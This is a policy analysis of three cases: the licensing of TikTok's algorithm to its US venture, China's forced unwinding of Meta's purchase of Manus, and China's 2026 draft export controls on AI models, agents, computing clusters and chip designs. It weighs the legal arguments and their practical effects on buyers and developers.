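A recommendation model quickly becomes outdated as new songs, jokes and news appear, but the venture can retrain it without ByteDance. The venture depends more on ByteDance for software improvements, especially those that keep the American app compatible with TikTok elsewhere. It could write its own improvements if it had the engineers and the license allowed it. But each change would make ByteDance's next update harder to merge, so over the years the venture would have to choose between its own version and the global one.

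Hygon had to develop AMD's processor design alone after the Entity List cut it off from AMD in 2019. If Beijing stopped further updates, the TikTok venture could probably develop the algorithm alone too, with some loss of quality. If the license ended, the venture could lose the legal right to use the code, even with a copy in Oracle's cloud.

### Does the license defeat the American law?

Senator Edward Markey thinks the license conflicts with at least the spirit of the 2024 act. In a letter to the venture's chief executive, Adam Presser, Markey (2026) called the license "the exact type of ongoing relationship" that Congress had wanted to prohibit. Markey had opposed the act and wanted TikTok to stay online, so he had no interest in reviving the ban.

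Markey also doubted the safeguards. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code. In 2024, a Justice Department official told a court that Oracle had estimated it would take three years to review the source code. To finish in that time, reviewers would have to cover about 1.8 million lines a day, which would require automated tools. The official added that a review could not establish whether features would be used for commercial or malicious purposes.

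Updates make the review harder. Markey imagined ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security fix. Installing the fix quickly would expose users to manipulation, but if the venture studied it first, hackers would have time to exploit the flaw. He asked for a copy of the license and asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or kept a continuing role.

FDD's *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026) goes further, arguing that the arrangement probably breaks the act because ByteDance keeps control of the source code. Sifaoui's *The TikTok saga* (2026) states that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates based on ByteDance's intellectual property. Those limits on Oracle would be a serious weakness, but they are hard to confirm without the license and hard to reconcile with Trump's order, which puts the operation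 of the algorithm and code under the venture's control.

In March 2026, almost three months before Markey wrote, the venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, told the White House that the venture "operates as an independent entity, separate from ByteDance" and was retraining, testing and updating the algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted this account in July. Its *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) concluded that ByteDance no longer "developed" the American app, because the venture was revising the app's most critical software component. On August 10, the White House budget director, Vought, lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices in *Rescission of M-23-13* (2026).

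The opinion supports the venture less than it appears to. The lawyers were interpreting an older law about government phones, which does not mention cooperation over an algorithm, and they relied on the venture's own letter for the facts about retraining. They also treated retraining as a reason not to attribute the current codebase to ByteDance, but a company can completely retrain a model without changing the code it runs.

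Whether the license violates the 2024 act depends mostly on ByteDance's role, which Markey asked about. If the venture received one copy of the algorithm, may change it freely and only pays for it, the two companies have a financial relationship but need not cooperate on running the algorithm. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates and engineers, they plainly cooperate. The act bans "any" such cooperation, even if Oracle monitors it.

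The arrangements outside the license may be harder to defend. ByteDance's companies sell the advertising on an app that the venture runs, and they manage the app's connection to the rest of TikTok. This work probably requires regular contact and some exchange of data, and the act rules out both an operational relationship and a data-sharing agreement. Trump's order nevertheless finds that the deal precludes any such relationship.

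That finding matters more than the critics' reading because the act leaves the decision to the president and enforcement to the attorney general. Investors in TikTok's competitors have tried to get around this by asking a federal appeals court in Washington to review the deal. A former TikTok employee sought to join them under a pseudonym and alleges a deep and continuing operational relationship with ByteDance (Ballou, 2026, *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*).

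The government planned to seek dismissal. It could argue that the investors missed the act's 90-day limit on challenges, since they sued on March 5, 2026, more than five months after Trump's order. The investors could answer that the order made the finding depend on agreements the parties had not yet signed, and that they sued within six weeks of the closing.

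## China's reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025, Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought the AI agent developer Manus for about $2 billion. Meta acquired the whole company, whereas ByteDance licensed its algorithm to TikTok's American venture but kept ownership of the technology. Manus had started in China but had moved to Singapore about six months before the purchase, so formally an American company was buying a Singaporean one. On April 27, 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the purchase. Manus was independent again by September.

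MOFCOM had first raised the issue of export controls, but the order came from the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks. That office can judge an acquisition as a whole without finding that it involves a listed technology.

### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in April 2022, where its engineers developed the early version of the product. It had a Singapore company by about 2023, according to a chronology that a Chinese disputes lawyer wrote for the legal publisher Chambers.

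Manus went online by invitation only in March 2025. It divides a user's task into steps and assigns them to different large language models. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* recounts that people resold invitation codes because demand was so high, but that engineers argued over whether Manus was a technical breakthrough or a clever combination of other companies' models.

That spring the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus and took a board seat. Press reports put the company's value at about $500 million. In the summer Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore and laid off others. It also dropped a planned partnership with Alibaba, a former employee said in City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore*. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco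 and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

Meta announced the purchase on December 29. The reported price of $2 billion to $2.5 billion was at least four times Manus's reported value in the spring. A Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, according to Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025). Manus's early backers had reportedly included the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG. The promise addressed American worries about Chinese influence, but it also made clear to Beijing that China would keep no share in the company.

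### Four months of review

On January 8, 2026, MOFCOM spokesman He Yadong said the ministry would assess whether the purchase complied with rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that officials were asking whether Manus had needed an export license to move its staff and technology to Singapore. Cui Fan, the professor who had said in 2020 that a TikTok sale needed Chinese approval, had called for an investigation. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*, however, China might not penalize Manus, because the company seemed to have left the country completely.

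In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being. Other outlets described this as a travel restriction. Chambers points out that the Journal called it guidance, not a formal exit ban, and that MOFCOM said on April 2 that it was not aware of the matter. Few executives would ignore such guidance, even without a formal ban.

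The one-sentence order of April 27 prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and required the parties to withdraw the transaction. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) identifies the order as the first to undo a completed deal under China's current security review rules, which took effect in January 2021.

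### Which investments the security review covers

The rules apply to foreign investment that "affects or may affect national security". Investors must report a deal before completing it if it is in the defense industry or near a military site, or if it gives a foreign investor "actual control" of a business in another important sector. Those sectors include "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies", but the rules do not define either phrase. UNCTAD, the UN trade agency, provides the full text in its *Investment Laws Navigator*.

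An investor has actual control if any of the following is true:

- It holds more than 50 percent of the shares.
- It holds less, but its votes can significantly affect decisions by the board or shareholders.
- It can significantly affect the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology in some other way.

Meta bought all of Manus, so it met the first test. The third test is much wider, because an investor with a small stake could meet it by having a board seat and a contract that grants a say over hiring or product plans.

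After a company reports a deal, the office has 15 working days to decide whether to review it. A general review takes up to 30 more working days and a special review another 60, which the office can extend. The parties may not complete the deal in the meantime. The office can clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already completed a prohibited deal, they must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation before the deal.

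Neither Meta nor Manus reported the purchase, according to Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer quoted in state-affiliated commentary. The office can demand a report on an undeclared deal, and the rules set no deadline for that demand. The NDRC could therefore still demand a report from a foreign company that bought a relocated Chinese start-up several years ago.

### How the review reached a Singapore company

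The rules cover investment made "directly or indirectly" within China, and the word "indirectly" probably extends them to the purchase in Singapore. Chambers reasons that the NDRC treated Manus as one continuing project, because its product, technology and team began in China and changed little after the company relocated. On this view, the purchase was an indirect investment in a Chinese business. The NDRC's use of the word "project" instead of a company name fits this reading.

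Chinese commentators call this approach "look-through review", in which officials look past the company that signs the contract and examine where its technology, staff and data came from. Shen told a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that the review would cover whether the algorithms were critical, whether the core team had done its research mainly in China, and where the training data came from.

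The argument is stronger if Meta's purchase also affected a company that still existed in China. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the original Chinese company as dissolved, but a lawyer cited by CCTV said it still existed but had lost its core functions. If it had been dissolved, the NDRC based its claim on where Manus had worked in the past. That would be a much broader claim, because many founders have worked in China.

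### Why the NDRC did not rely on export controls

The Catalogue had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. Officials could have tried to fit part of Manus into an existing entry, but much of the product's value lay in how its parts worked together.

If Manus needed an export license, it probably needed one when it moved its technology to Singapore in 2025, before Meta bought it. Officials could have punished Manus for the move, but they could not have used export controls to undo the later sale, as O'Melveny and Morgan Lewis both note. Antitrust law might have allowed them to intervene, but the market regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons.

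| What Meta acquired | Reach of an export license | Reach of the security review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software developed in China | Only if a listing covers it | Yes |
| The engineers' skill | Only restricted technology that they pass on | Yes, as part of the deal |
| User and training data | Generally none, since separate data rules apply | Yes, as part of the deal |
| Ownership and control of future products | None | Yes |

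Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarizes the CCTV-affiliated commentary's explanation that the NDRC chose the security review because such a review evaluates a transaction as a whole. A license covers a particular technology at a particular time, but whoever owns the company also decides what its engineers build next and who may use it.

The security review applies only to investments, so it would not have stopped Manus from moving to Singapore and staying independent, or Meta from hiring some of the engineers one by one. If Meta had licensed the software without gaining influence over the company, officials would probably have had to return to export controls.

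### Critics and the Chinese reply

Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* raises the legal questions of how rules about investment within China apply to a company in Singapore, and what Beijing could have done if the parties had refused to obey. The rules set no fines. A company that fails to report a deal and then refuses an order to report it may have to sell what it bought. It also gets a bad entry in China's national credit records, which would matter little to a company with no Chinese business.

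Meta obeyed the order anyway. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power over a deal depends on the ties the buyer and founders still have there. China blocks Meta's social networks, but Chinese companies advertise on them to reach customers abroad. Officials had also reportedly told two Manus executives to stay in China. The case therefore doesn't show whether Beijing could enforce such an order if the buyer had no Chinese customers and the founders' families had all left China.

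The order's lack of reasons is harder to defend. Chinese law makes security review decisions final, with no administrative appeal or lawsuit. Chambers says the rules give companies several chances to explain themselves, change the deal or accept conditions before a decision, and that a prohibition probably means such talks failed. A researcher at a MOFCOM think tank likewise told CCTV that officials had consulted the parties. But consultation helps only the companies involved, and a founder planning the next sale cannot learn from the order which part of Manus's history mattered.

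State-affiliated media tried to explain the decision. Yuyuan Tantian, a CCTV-affiliated account, headlined its commentary "The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad." It argued that Chinese companies could still expand overseas and raise money, and that the problem was developing technology with Chinese resources, then moving the company offshore and selling it entirely to a foreign giant. The Global Times, a state newspaper, added that clear security boundaries would reassure investors and that the United States, the European Union and Japan have similar reviews.

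The comparison with other countries is partly fair, since the American order to sell TikTok in 2020 also applied to a deal that ByteDance had completed three years earlier. But the claim about clear boundaries is weak, because the supposed boundaries appeared in press commentary and interviews, not in China's order. The reassurance about raising money is also hard to reconcile with a Bloomberg report, three days before China's order, that the country was considering requiring leading technology companies to get approval before accepting American investment.

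Officials may also have had an industrial motive. Zhou, a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, suggests in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that they saw the sale as strengthening American technology at China's expense. The Chambers article defends the order partly as protection for Chinese AI, because a foreign giant might buy a promising company to remove a competitor. Trivium warns that the order could instead lead founders to avoid starting companies in China at all. The look-through gives them a reason to leave early, since Chinese officials have much less to trace if a founder leaves before writing any code. But if Beijing had let the sale stand, other start-ups could have followed Manus's example.

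### American rules that encouraged the move

US outbound investment rules, which restrict what Americans may fund abroad, had already made it hard for an AI company based in China to raise American money. President Biden ordered the rules in August 2023, and the Treasury Department's version took effect on January 2, 2025. The rules prohibit some American investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and certain AI systems, and require investors to notify the Treasury of others.

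According to Morgan Lewis, pension funds and other large investors worry about "China exposure", so venture capital firms ask start-ups with Chinese origins to restructure. Contracts may require key staff to leave China and the company to stop serving Chinese customers, sometimes by blocking Chinese internet addresses. Some contracts require the company to buy back the investor's shares if a regulator acts against it.

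Manus made several of the same changes within months of Benchmark's investment. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes Manus's reincorporation in Singapore as a way around the US restrictions. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove that Benchmark asked for the move.

The steps that make a company look less Chinese to Washington can look to Beijing like taking Chinese technology abroad. Morgan Lewis also expects the NDRC's order to affect American decisions. Investors could previously argue that a company was no longerChinese once it had moved, but the Treasury can now answer that Beijing still has the power to undo its sale. That power may not show that the company is still Chinese, because a government can claim power over a company it does not control in practice. Investors would still be taking a risk by relying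 on the company's move.

The United States is also tightening its restrictions on investment in China. Congress wrote the outbound investment program into law in December 2025. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed rules that would prohibit American investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system (WilmerHale, *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments*, 2026). The rules would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). The deadline for comments is December 7, 2026 (US Treasury, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026).

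American officials did not publicly protest against the Manus order. Geopolitechs suggests that some of them had been uneasy about the purchase themselves.

### How Meta and Manus separated

When the order came, Meta had owned Manus for four months and had integrated its operations. From the start of June, Meta shut Manus and its staff out of its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a memo told staff to move existing Manus projects to Meta's systems.

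Separating customer data took longer. On August 11, Manus announced that it would delete data some users had generated since December 29, the day of the purchase. These users had until August 23 to back up their data, then lost access to their accounts for two days and could restore the backup from August 25. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus said that the deletion was part of the separation and that regulations in "specific jurisdictions", which it did not name, required it. Manus formally resumed independent operations on September 1, with its founders still in charge.

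Code and know-how are harder to return than accounts. Meta can delete its copies of Manus's source code and cut off access, and a court or auditor could partly verify this. But a Meta engineer who spent months studying how Manus plans its tasks will still remember the method. If a company has trained a model on an acquired firm's records, deleting the records does not remove what the model learned from them. The company would have to retrain an earlier version without those records, which can be very expensive. The NDRC faced the same difficulty as BIS did with Hygon and AMD's designs, and it has not published what it required on any of these points.

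In June the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back from Meta. In October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The article does not list Benchmark among the participants or give the amount Meta got back.

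The order required the parties to restore Manus to what it was before Meta's purchase, an independent company based in Singapore. It did not require Manus to return to China. The new funding may bring Manus closer to China, since The Information reported in June that the company was considering a joint venture incorporated there, which could lead to a listing in Hong Kong. If Manus forms the venture and the Treasury adopts its proposal, American venture capital firms may be unable to invest in Manus again.

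The separation has not visibly hurt Manus's business. The Information put its annualized revenue at about $500 million in June, five times what it was when Meta bought the company. Much of that growth came while Meta owned Manus, so it is weak evidence of how the company will do alone.

### What buyers now check

Buyers used to look mainly at where an AI company was registered and who owned it. Lawyers now advise tracing the product back to its first version. Morgan Lewis tells buyers to ask where engineers developed the core technology, where they gained their expertise and how the current company obtained the intellectual property. A transfer from a Beijing company to a Singapore one should have left contracts, payment records and perhaps export filings. If those are missing, the buyer may be taking on a violation by the founders.

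If the answers point to China, the buyer has to decide whether to approach the NDRC. O'Melveny suggests considering this even if the company has moved abroad. The office could reply within 15 working days that no review is necessary. A full review would take up to 105 working days, or about five months, before any extension. A start-up's product may be out of date by then, but Meta spent about as long separating from Manus after the order.

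The contract can reduce the damage. Chambers recommends making important approvals a condition of completing the sale, so that the buyer does not pay or receive source code until officials have decided. The parties should also agree on who bears the loss if a government intervenes later. Keeping their staff, data and software separate until they have clearance would make a reversal much easier.

Venture capital firms have fewer ways to protect themselves. A fund with a small stake can lose its chance to sell if Beijing blocks the buyer, and it usually cannot negotiate with the NDRC or change the deal. Benchmark's investment would have been very profitable at the price Meta paid, but the order showed that investors can lose such a profit even after a sale has closed.

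Morgan Lewis suggests two lower-risk alternatives to an acquisition: licensing the technology, or putting only less sensitive parts of it into a joint venture. Both are still subject to China's technology export rules. Since October 2026, buyers have also had to check whether they must register a change of control with MOFCOM.

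## China's 2026 draft list of controlled AI technologies

When Meta bought Manus, the Catalogue had no specific entry for AI agents or large language models. On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding both, along with technology for computing clusters and AI chips. Their draft has 40 new entries, 23 of them on AI. The rest cover solar power and biomedicine.

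The draft would let people abroad keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, with no license required. A Chinese developer would need a license before giving a foreign customer an unpublished copy of a leading model. The ministries began collecting information before the list was final, and since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

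### The draft list and the registration duty

The ministries issued the draft and the registration duty together in Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), but only the duty took effect immediately. They invited comments on the draft until November 15. Of the 40 technologies, 14 would go into the prohibited part of the Catalogue and 26 into the restricted part, where exports require a license.

These bans and license requirements start only when a final list takes effect. The announcement gives no date, and the ministries took from July 2018 to August 2020 to finalize an earlier draft. A company about to sign a contract should check whether the final list is out, because the registration duty ends and licensing begins on the day that list takes effect.

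Until then, the exporter has to register on a MOFCOM website in any of four situations:

- It transfers ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property.
- It licenses technology located in China for use abroad.
- A foreign party becomes the owner or actual controller of technology located in China.
- MOFCOM notifies it that some other kind of export needs registration.

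The form asks for the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. Exports that were already under way also count, so a company halfway through a two-year licensing deal has to register. China's Ministry of Commerce said in published answers to reporters that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Registration appears to require only notification, since the announcement mentions no approval step or waiting period. But MOFCOM said it wanted to guard against export risks as well as learn about demand. If a registration worried officials, they could use other powers, such as an investment security review.

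The third situation extends the duty to company sales. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, expects the duty to affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. If the duty had existed in 2025 and Manus's agent had met the draft's thresholds, Manus would probably have had to register when it moved its technology to Singapore, months before Meta bought the company.

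Rong (荣, 2026) writes in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, published in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, that the Manus case pushed the new controls forward. Rong discusses them alongside State Council rules on outbound investment that took effect on July 1, 2026. Those rules govern the movement of companies and their shares, while the Catalogue defines which technologies are sensitive.

### Which models need a license

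The draft sorts models partly by their training data. It would bar developers from exporting a model that provides a service and was trained on China's "core data", and would require a license if the model was trained on "important data". Under China's Data Security Law, core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests, and important data is the tier below it. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuan Tantian, notes that a model's size makes no difference here. A small model trained on detailed records of the power grid could therefore face tighter controls than a general chatbot a hundred times larger.

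A foreign buyer has little chance of checking this and would have to rely on the developer's word, because weights do not come with a list of the records used to train them.

The draft also covers the core technology of the most powerful models, such as their weights, source code and training methods. According to Rong, a model falls under this entry if it meets any one of three tests:

- Training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
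- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers also called weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first figure matches the threshold in the repealed American entry for closed model weights. The other two tests may matter more for Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips. Rong applies the tests to four newer models.

| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Published weights |
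|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | More than 2 trillion | Size | Yes |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | More than 2 trillion | Size | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Global top ten | Yes |

Of these, only ERNIE 5.0 would feel much effect, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

The top-ten test is the hardest to apply. Leaderboards rank models differently, and positions change within weeks. A model might rank eighth when a developer starts talking to a customer and fourteenth by delivery. Unless the ministries specify a leaderboard and a date for determining rank, a careful developer would have to treat every strong model as restricted.

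The advantage of the top-ten test is that it can never cover more than ten models, many of which are American. The other two tests, 10²⁶ operations and 2 trillion parameters, will cover more and more ordinary models as developers spend more on training, unless officials raise the limits. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the Catalogue but has given no schedule, so a company cannot plan a contract around that promise.

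### Agents, computing clusters and chip designs

For agents, Rong reports three thresholds, any one of which is enough to require a license.

| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Planning | Handles chains of at least 20 subtasks, divides tasks with at least 80 percent accuracy and completes at least 90 percent of the subtasks |
| Teamwork | At least 60 agents work together, take no more than twice as long as a single agent and reach at least 85 percent consistency |
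| Tool use | Chooses among at least 200 outside tools with at least 90 percent accuracy, and succeeds at least 90 percent of the time when combining three or more kinds |

The planning threshold is lower than it sounds. If an agent completes each subtask 90 percent of the time, with independent failures and no retries, its chance of finishing a chain of 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. An agent that unreliable would be hard to sell in late 2026, so many commercial products probably meet the threshold. Rong expects the threshold to affect office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if their makers transfer them abroad or install them on foreign customers' machines.

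Developers could also design products to stay below the thresholds, as Nvidia did with the H20. An agent that supports 199 tools would fall below one of them and be almost as useful to customers as one that supports 200. Test results also depend on who chooses the tasks, since the same agent may complete 95 percent of simple subtasks and 70 percent of difficult ones.

The draft list separately covers agents that make fast decisions in changing situations if they plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents at once, control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds, and beat 90 percent of humans in standard games. Rong sees this as a control on military technology, but notes that systems from Tencent and NetEase already beat professional players at complex video games. Companies could still export the games, but might need a license for the decision software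 behind them.

An agent's intended use can determine whether exporting it would require a license or be banned. The draft would ban the export of high-performing agents built specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, defense or core government work. Yuyuan Tantian and Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) report this entry in nearly the same words.

For computing clusters, the draft covers methods of making 10,000 or more AI chips work as one machine. These include fast links between chips, software that keeps a training run going when parts fail, and ways to combine different kinds of chip. According to Rong, a Chinese company would need a license to sell a complete data center of this size to a customer in the Middle East or Southeast Asia, or to hand over the source code of its management software. A company that builds and runs the center itself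 would get an automatic license, which officials grant without weighing the individual case. US officials showed a similar preference for their own country's operators in the Gulf.

The chip entries cover designs for AI processors, flash storage and memory. Rong lists manufacturing at 14 nanometers or finer, floating-point arithmetic and advanced packaging among the features that make a design subject to control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions designs that place chips side by side or stack them in one package. Rong thinks the thresholds are low enough to cover the main Chinese chip designers, such as Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon and the memory maker CXMT.

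These companies could still sell finished chips abroad, because the draft does not cover products made with a listed technology, but they could not freely contribute their designs to a foreign joint venture. AMD contributed chip designs to a joint venture in Chengdu in 2016 without an export license, and Chinese officials now want to be able to stop similar transfers out of China.

A company sending a chip design to a foreign factory for manufacturing would get an automatic license. Chinese designers depend on such factories, so a slower procedure would have hurt them more than it hurt any foreign rival. The factory would still have to convince BIS that the chip is not controlled.

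### When use of a model counts as an export

MOFCOM applies the controls when restricted technology moves from China to another country. When someone in Paris uses a Chinese chatbot, the model stays on the company's server. MOFCOM therefore places use through APIs, websites, apps and online business software outside the controls, even if the model is on the restricted list, but it treats installing the same model on servers abroad as an export.

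MOFCOM would allow an automatic license for a Chinese company that runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad. The weights do leave China, but MOFCOM considers the risk manageable, presumably because the company still controls the machines and can keep customers from copying the weights. MOFCOM did not say whether a Chinese company that rents space on a foreign firm's cloud, and so has less control, would get the same treatment.

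MOFCOM's other exception is for "lightweight" deployment on the user's own device, such as a compact model on a phone. It applies even though the user then has the model's weights, which an API user does not. Officials probably assume that a model small enough for a phone is not very sensitive, but this may become less true as small models improve.

The distinction benefits Chinese AI companies, which can keep selling access worldwide without applying for permission. It also benefits the government, because foreign customers who depend on access can lose it. In June, foreign users lost access to two Anthropic models in a single day because of a US government order. A customer with its own copy of a model could keep using it, but the draft would make such copies harder to get.

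### Open releases and the first registrations

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their models, which is the main way foreign companies obtain them. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. A developer that wants to publish a restricted model in the future would first need an automatic license, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). MOFCOM says applicants for this license can export practically as soon as they file.

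A US developer can post its model weights online without a license or any filing. In China, publishing weights would count as an export, and the government would learn of each major release before it happened.

The exemption also does not cover the unpublished technology behind a public model. DeepSeek has published the full weights of V4-Pro under a permissive license, so anyone may run and modify it. But if DeepSeek has kept some of its training methods or an improved internal version private, sharing those with a foreign partner could still require an export license.

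Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for use overseas. DeepSeek's registration recorded the transfer of technology, which is separate from access to an online service. Foreigners had long been using DeepSeek's models, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) stresses that the registration did not give the company its first access to foreign markets.

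The report is good evidence that registration can be fast, but weaker evidence about how licensing will work. Its source is close to the government, had an interest in calming the market, and named no models or customers. Both companies are also the kind that officials would want to show succeeding. An application to send a closed model to a foreign defense contractor would be a harder test of licensing.

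### A European company that wants its own copy

Suppose a Danish insurer wants to run a Chinese model from the global top ten on its own servers in Copenhagen, to keep customers' medical records in the building. The model has 2 trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 2,000 gigabytes, which is more than 14 of Nvidia's H200 chips can hold. The insurer therefore needs two servers with eight chips each, and cannot describe this as lightweight deployment.

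What the developer has to do depends on how the insurer gets the model.

| How the insurer gets the model | Before the final list takes effect | Under the draft list |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Nothing | Nothing |
| Waits for the developer to publish a new model | Registers | Gets an automatic license |
| Receives unpublished weights for its own servers | Registers | Applies for an ordinary license |
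| Uses the model on the developer's own cloud in Europe | Probably registers | May get an automatic license |
| Uses an API to servers in China | Nothing | Nothing |

The insurer's simplest choice is a published model, because it can download the weights now and keep them whatever either government does later. Asking the developer for help is riskier, since Chinese rules count technical services as technology exports. If Chinese engineers adapt the model using unpublished methods, that help can itself be an export.

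The insurer may prefer a closed model because it reads medical files better. Before the final list takes effect, the developer would register the deal as a license for use abroad and state the recipient (the insurer), the country (Denmark), the purpose and the price. The announcement generally requires separate registrations unless an exporter sends several technologies to the same recipient at once. A contract to deliver a new version every three months could therefore require four registrations a year.

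Once the list is final, the same deal would go through the Catalogue's two-step procedure, which can take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations between the steps. In that time, a competitor may release a better model for free.

If the developer had trained the model on core data, no license would be available. The insurer should therefore ask for a written statement about the training data, proof of registration, and a refund if officials later refuse an update. Such a refusal would leave the insurer with an outdated system, even though the developer bears the legal duty in China.

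Renting the model on the developer's cloud in Frankfurt avoids most of the delay. But the records would then leave Copenhagen for machines controlled by a Chinese company, which the insurer wanted its own copy to prevent. Unless the model is public, the draft applies its longest procedure to customers who want their own copy, as those with sensitive data most likely will.

### Routine management, leverage or a brake on open models

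MOFCOM calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. It says the ministries have adjusted the Catalogue many times since 2001, adding and removing technologies. Some evidence supports this account. The ministries published a draft, took comments and set numerical thresholds for most entries. In July 2025 they added battery technologies, which CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* interprets as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in them. The 12 solar entries fit the same pattern.

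The drafting history also suggests ordinary lobbying. In July 2026 Trivium China discussed reports that MOFCOM was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls that could change how Chinese companies release model weights. Companies had reportedly warned regulators about tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had kept revising the AI entries and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The automatic license for open releases may be one result.

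The revision required registration of unfinished deals from the day it was announced, so "routine" describes it poorly. Yuyuan Tantian and experts quoted by Global Times also called it routine, but China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) quoted officials and experts who saw a "clear signal" of China's resolve to protect its core technologies.

Some observers see the list as leverage on Washington. Rong calls it a bargaining chip for negotiations on AI governance. Chinese President Xi Jinping had recently visited the United States, and the two governments had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods and begin talks on AI. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said the draft showed how fragile the truce was and warned that the United States might soon retaliate, China Money Network reported. Chinese researchers had also been studying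 how to choose technologies to restrict. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a framework for doing so from a study in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but nothing public shows that the ministries used the framework.

The AI part of the list is a weak threat to the United States. Rare earths gave Beijing leverage because American factories needed regular deliveries and had few other suppliers. American companies that use Chinese AI mostly download public weights or pay for an API, and the draft restricts neither. They would lose more if officials stopped approving new open releases, but Chinese developers would also lose the foreign users those releases attract. The solar entries may give Beijing more leverage, since countries that want their own solar factories often need Chinese production methods.

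A buyer's country would matter under China's controls, because MOFCOM promised easier treatment for exports that support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Yuyuan Tantian is therefore only partly right to argue that the United States sorts countries into friends and rivals while the draft regulates the act of exporting by objective technical standards. Developers can use the thresholds to determine which exports need a license, but not to predict which applications officials will approve.

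The concern about open models depends on how reliably officials grant the automatic license. On paper it is a formality, and the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations went through quickly. But requiring developers to file before publishing gives officials a chance to object, and they could withdraw the easier procedure without changing the list of technologies. Even one well-timed refusal would matter, because publication cannot be undone.

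Two of the security entries could give officials a reason to refuse. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and require a license for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. MOFCOM says it is concerned that criminals or hostile groups could use such technology to attack critical systems. Any strong general-purpose model can do some of this work, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. Open releases could continue much as before if officials applied the malicious-code entry only to specialized hacking tools. But if they applied it to a general model that hacks well, its developer could not publish the weights, because an automatic license does not cover prohibited technology.

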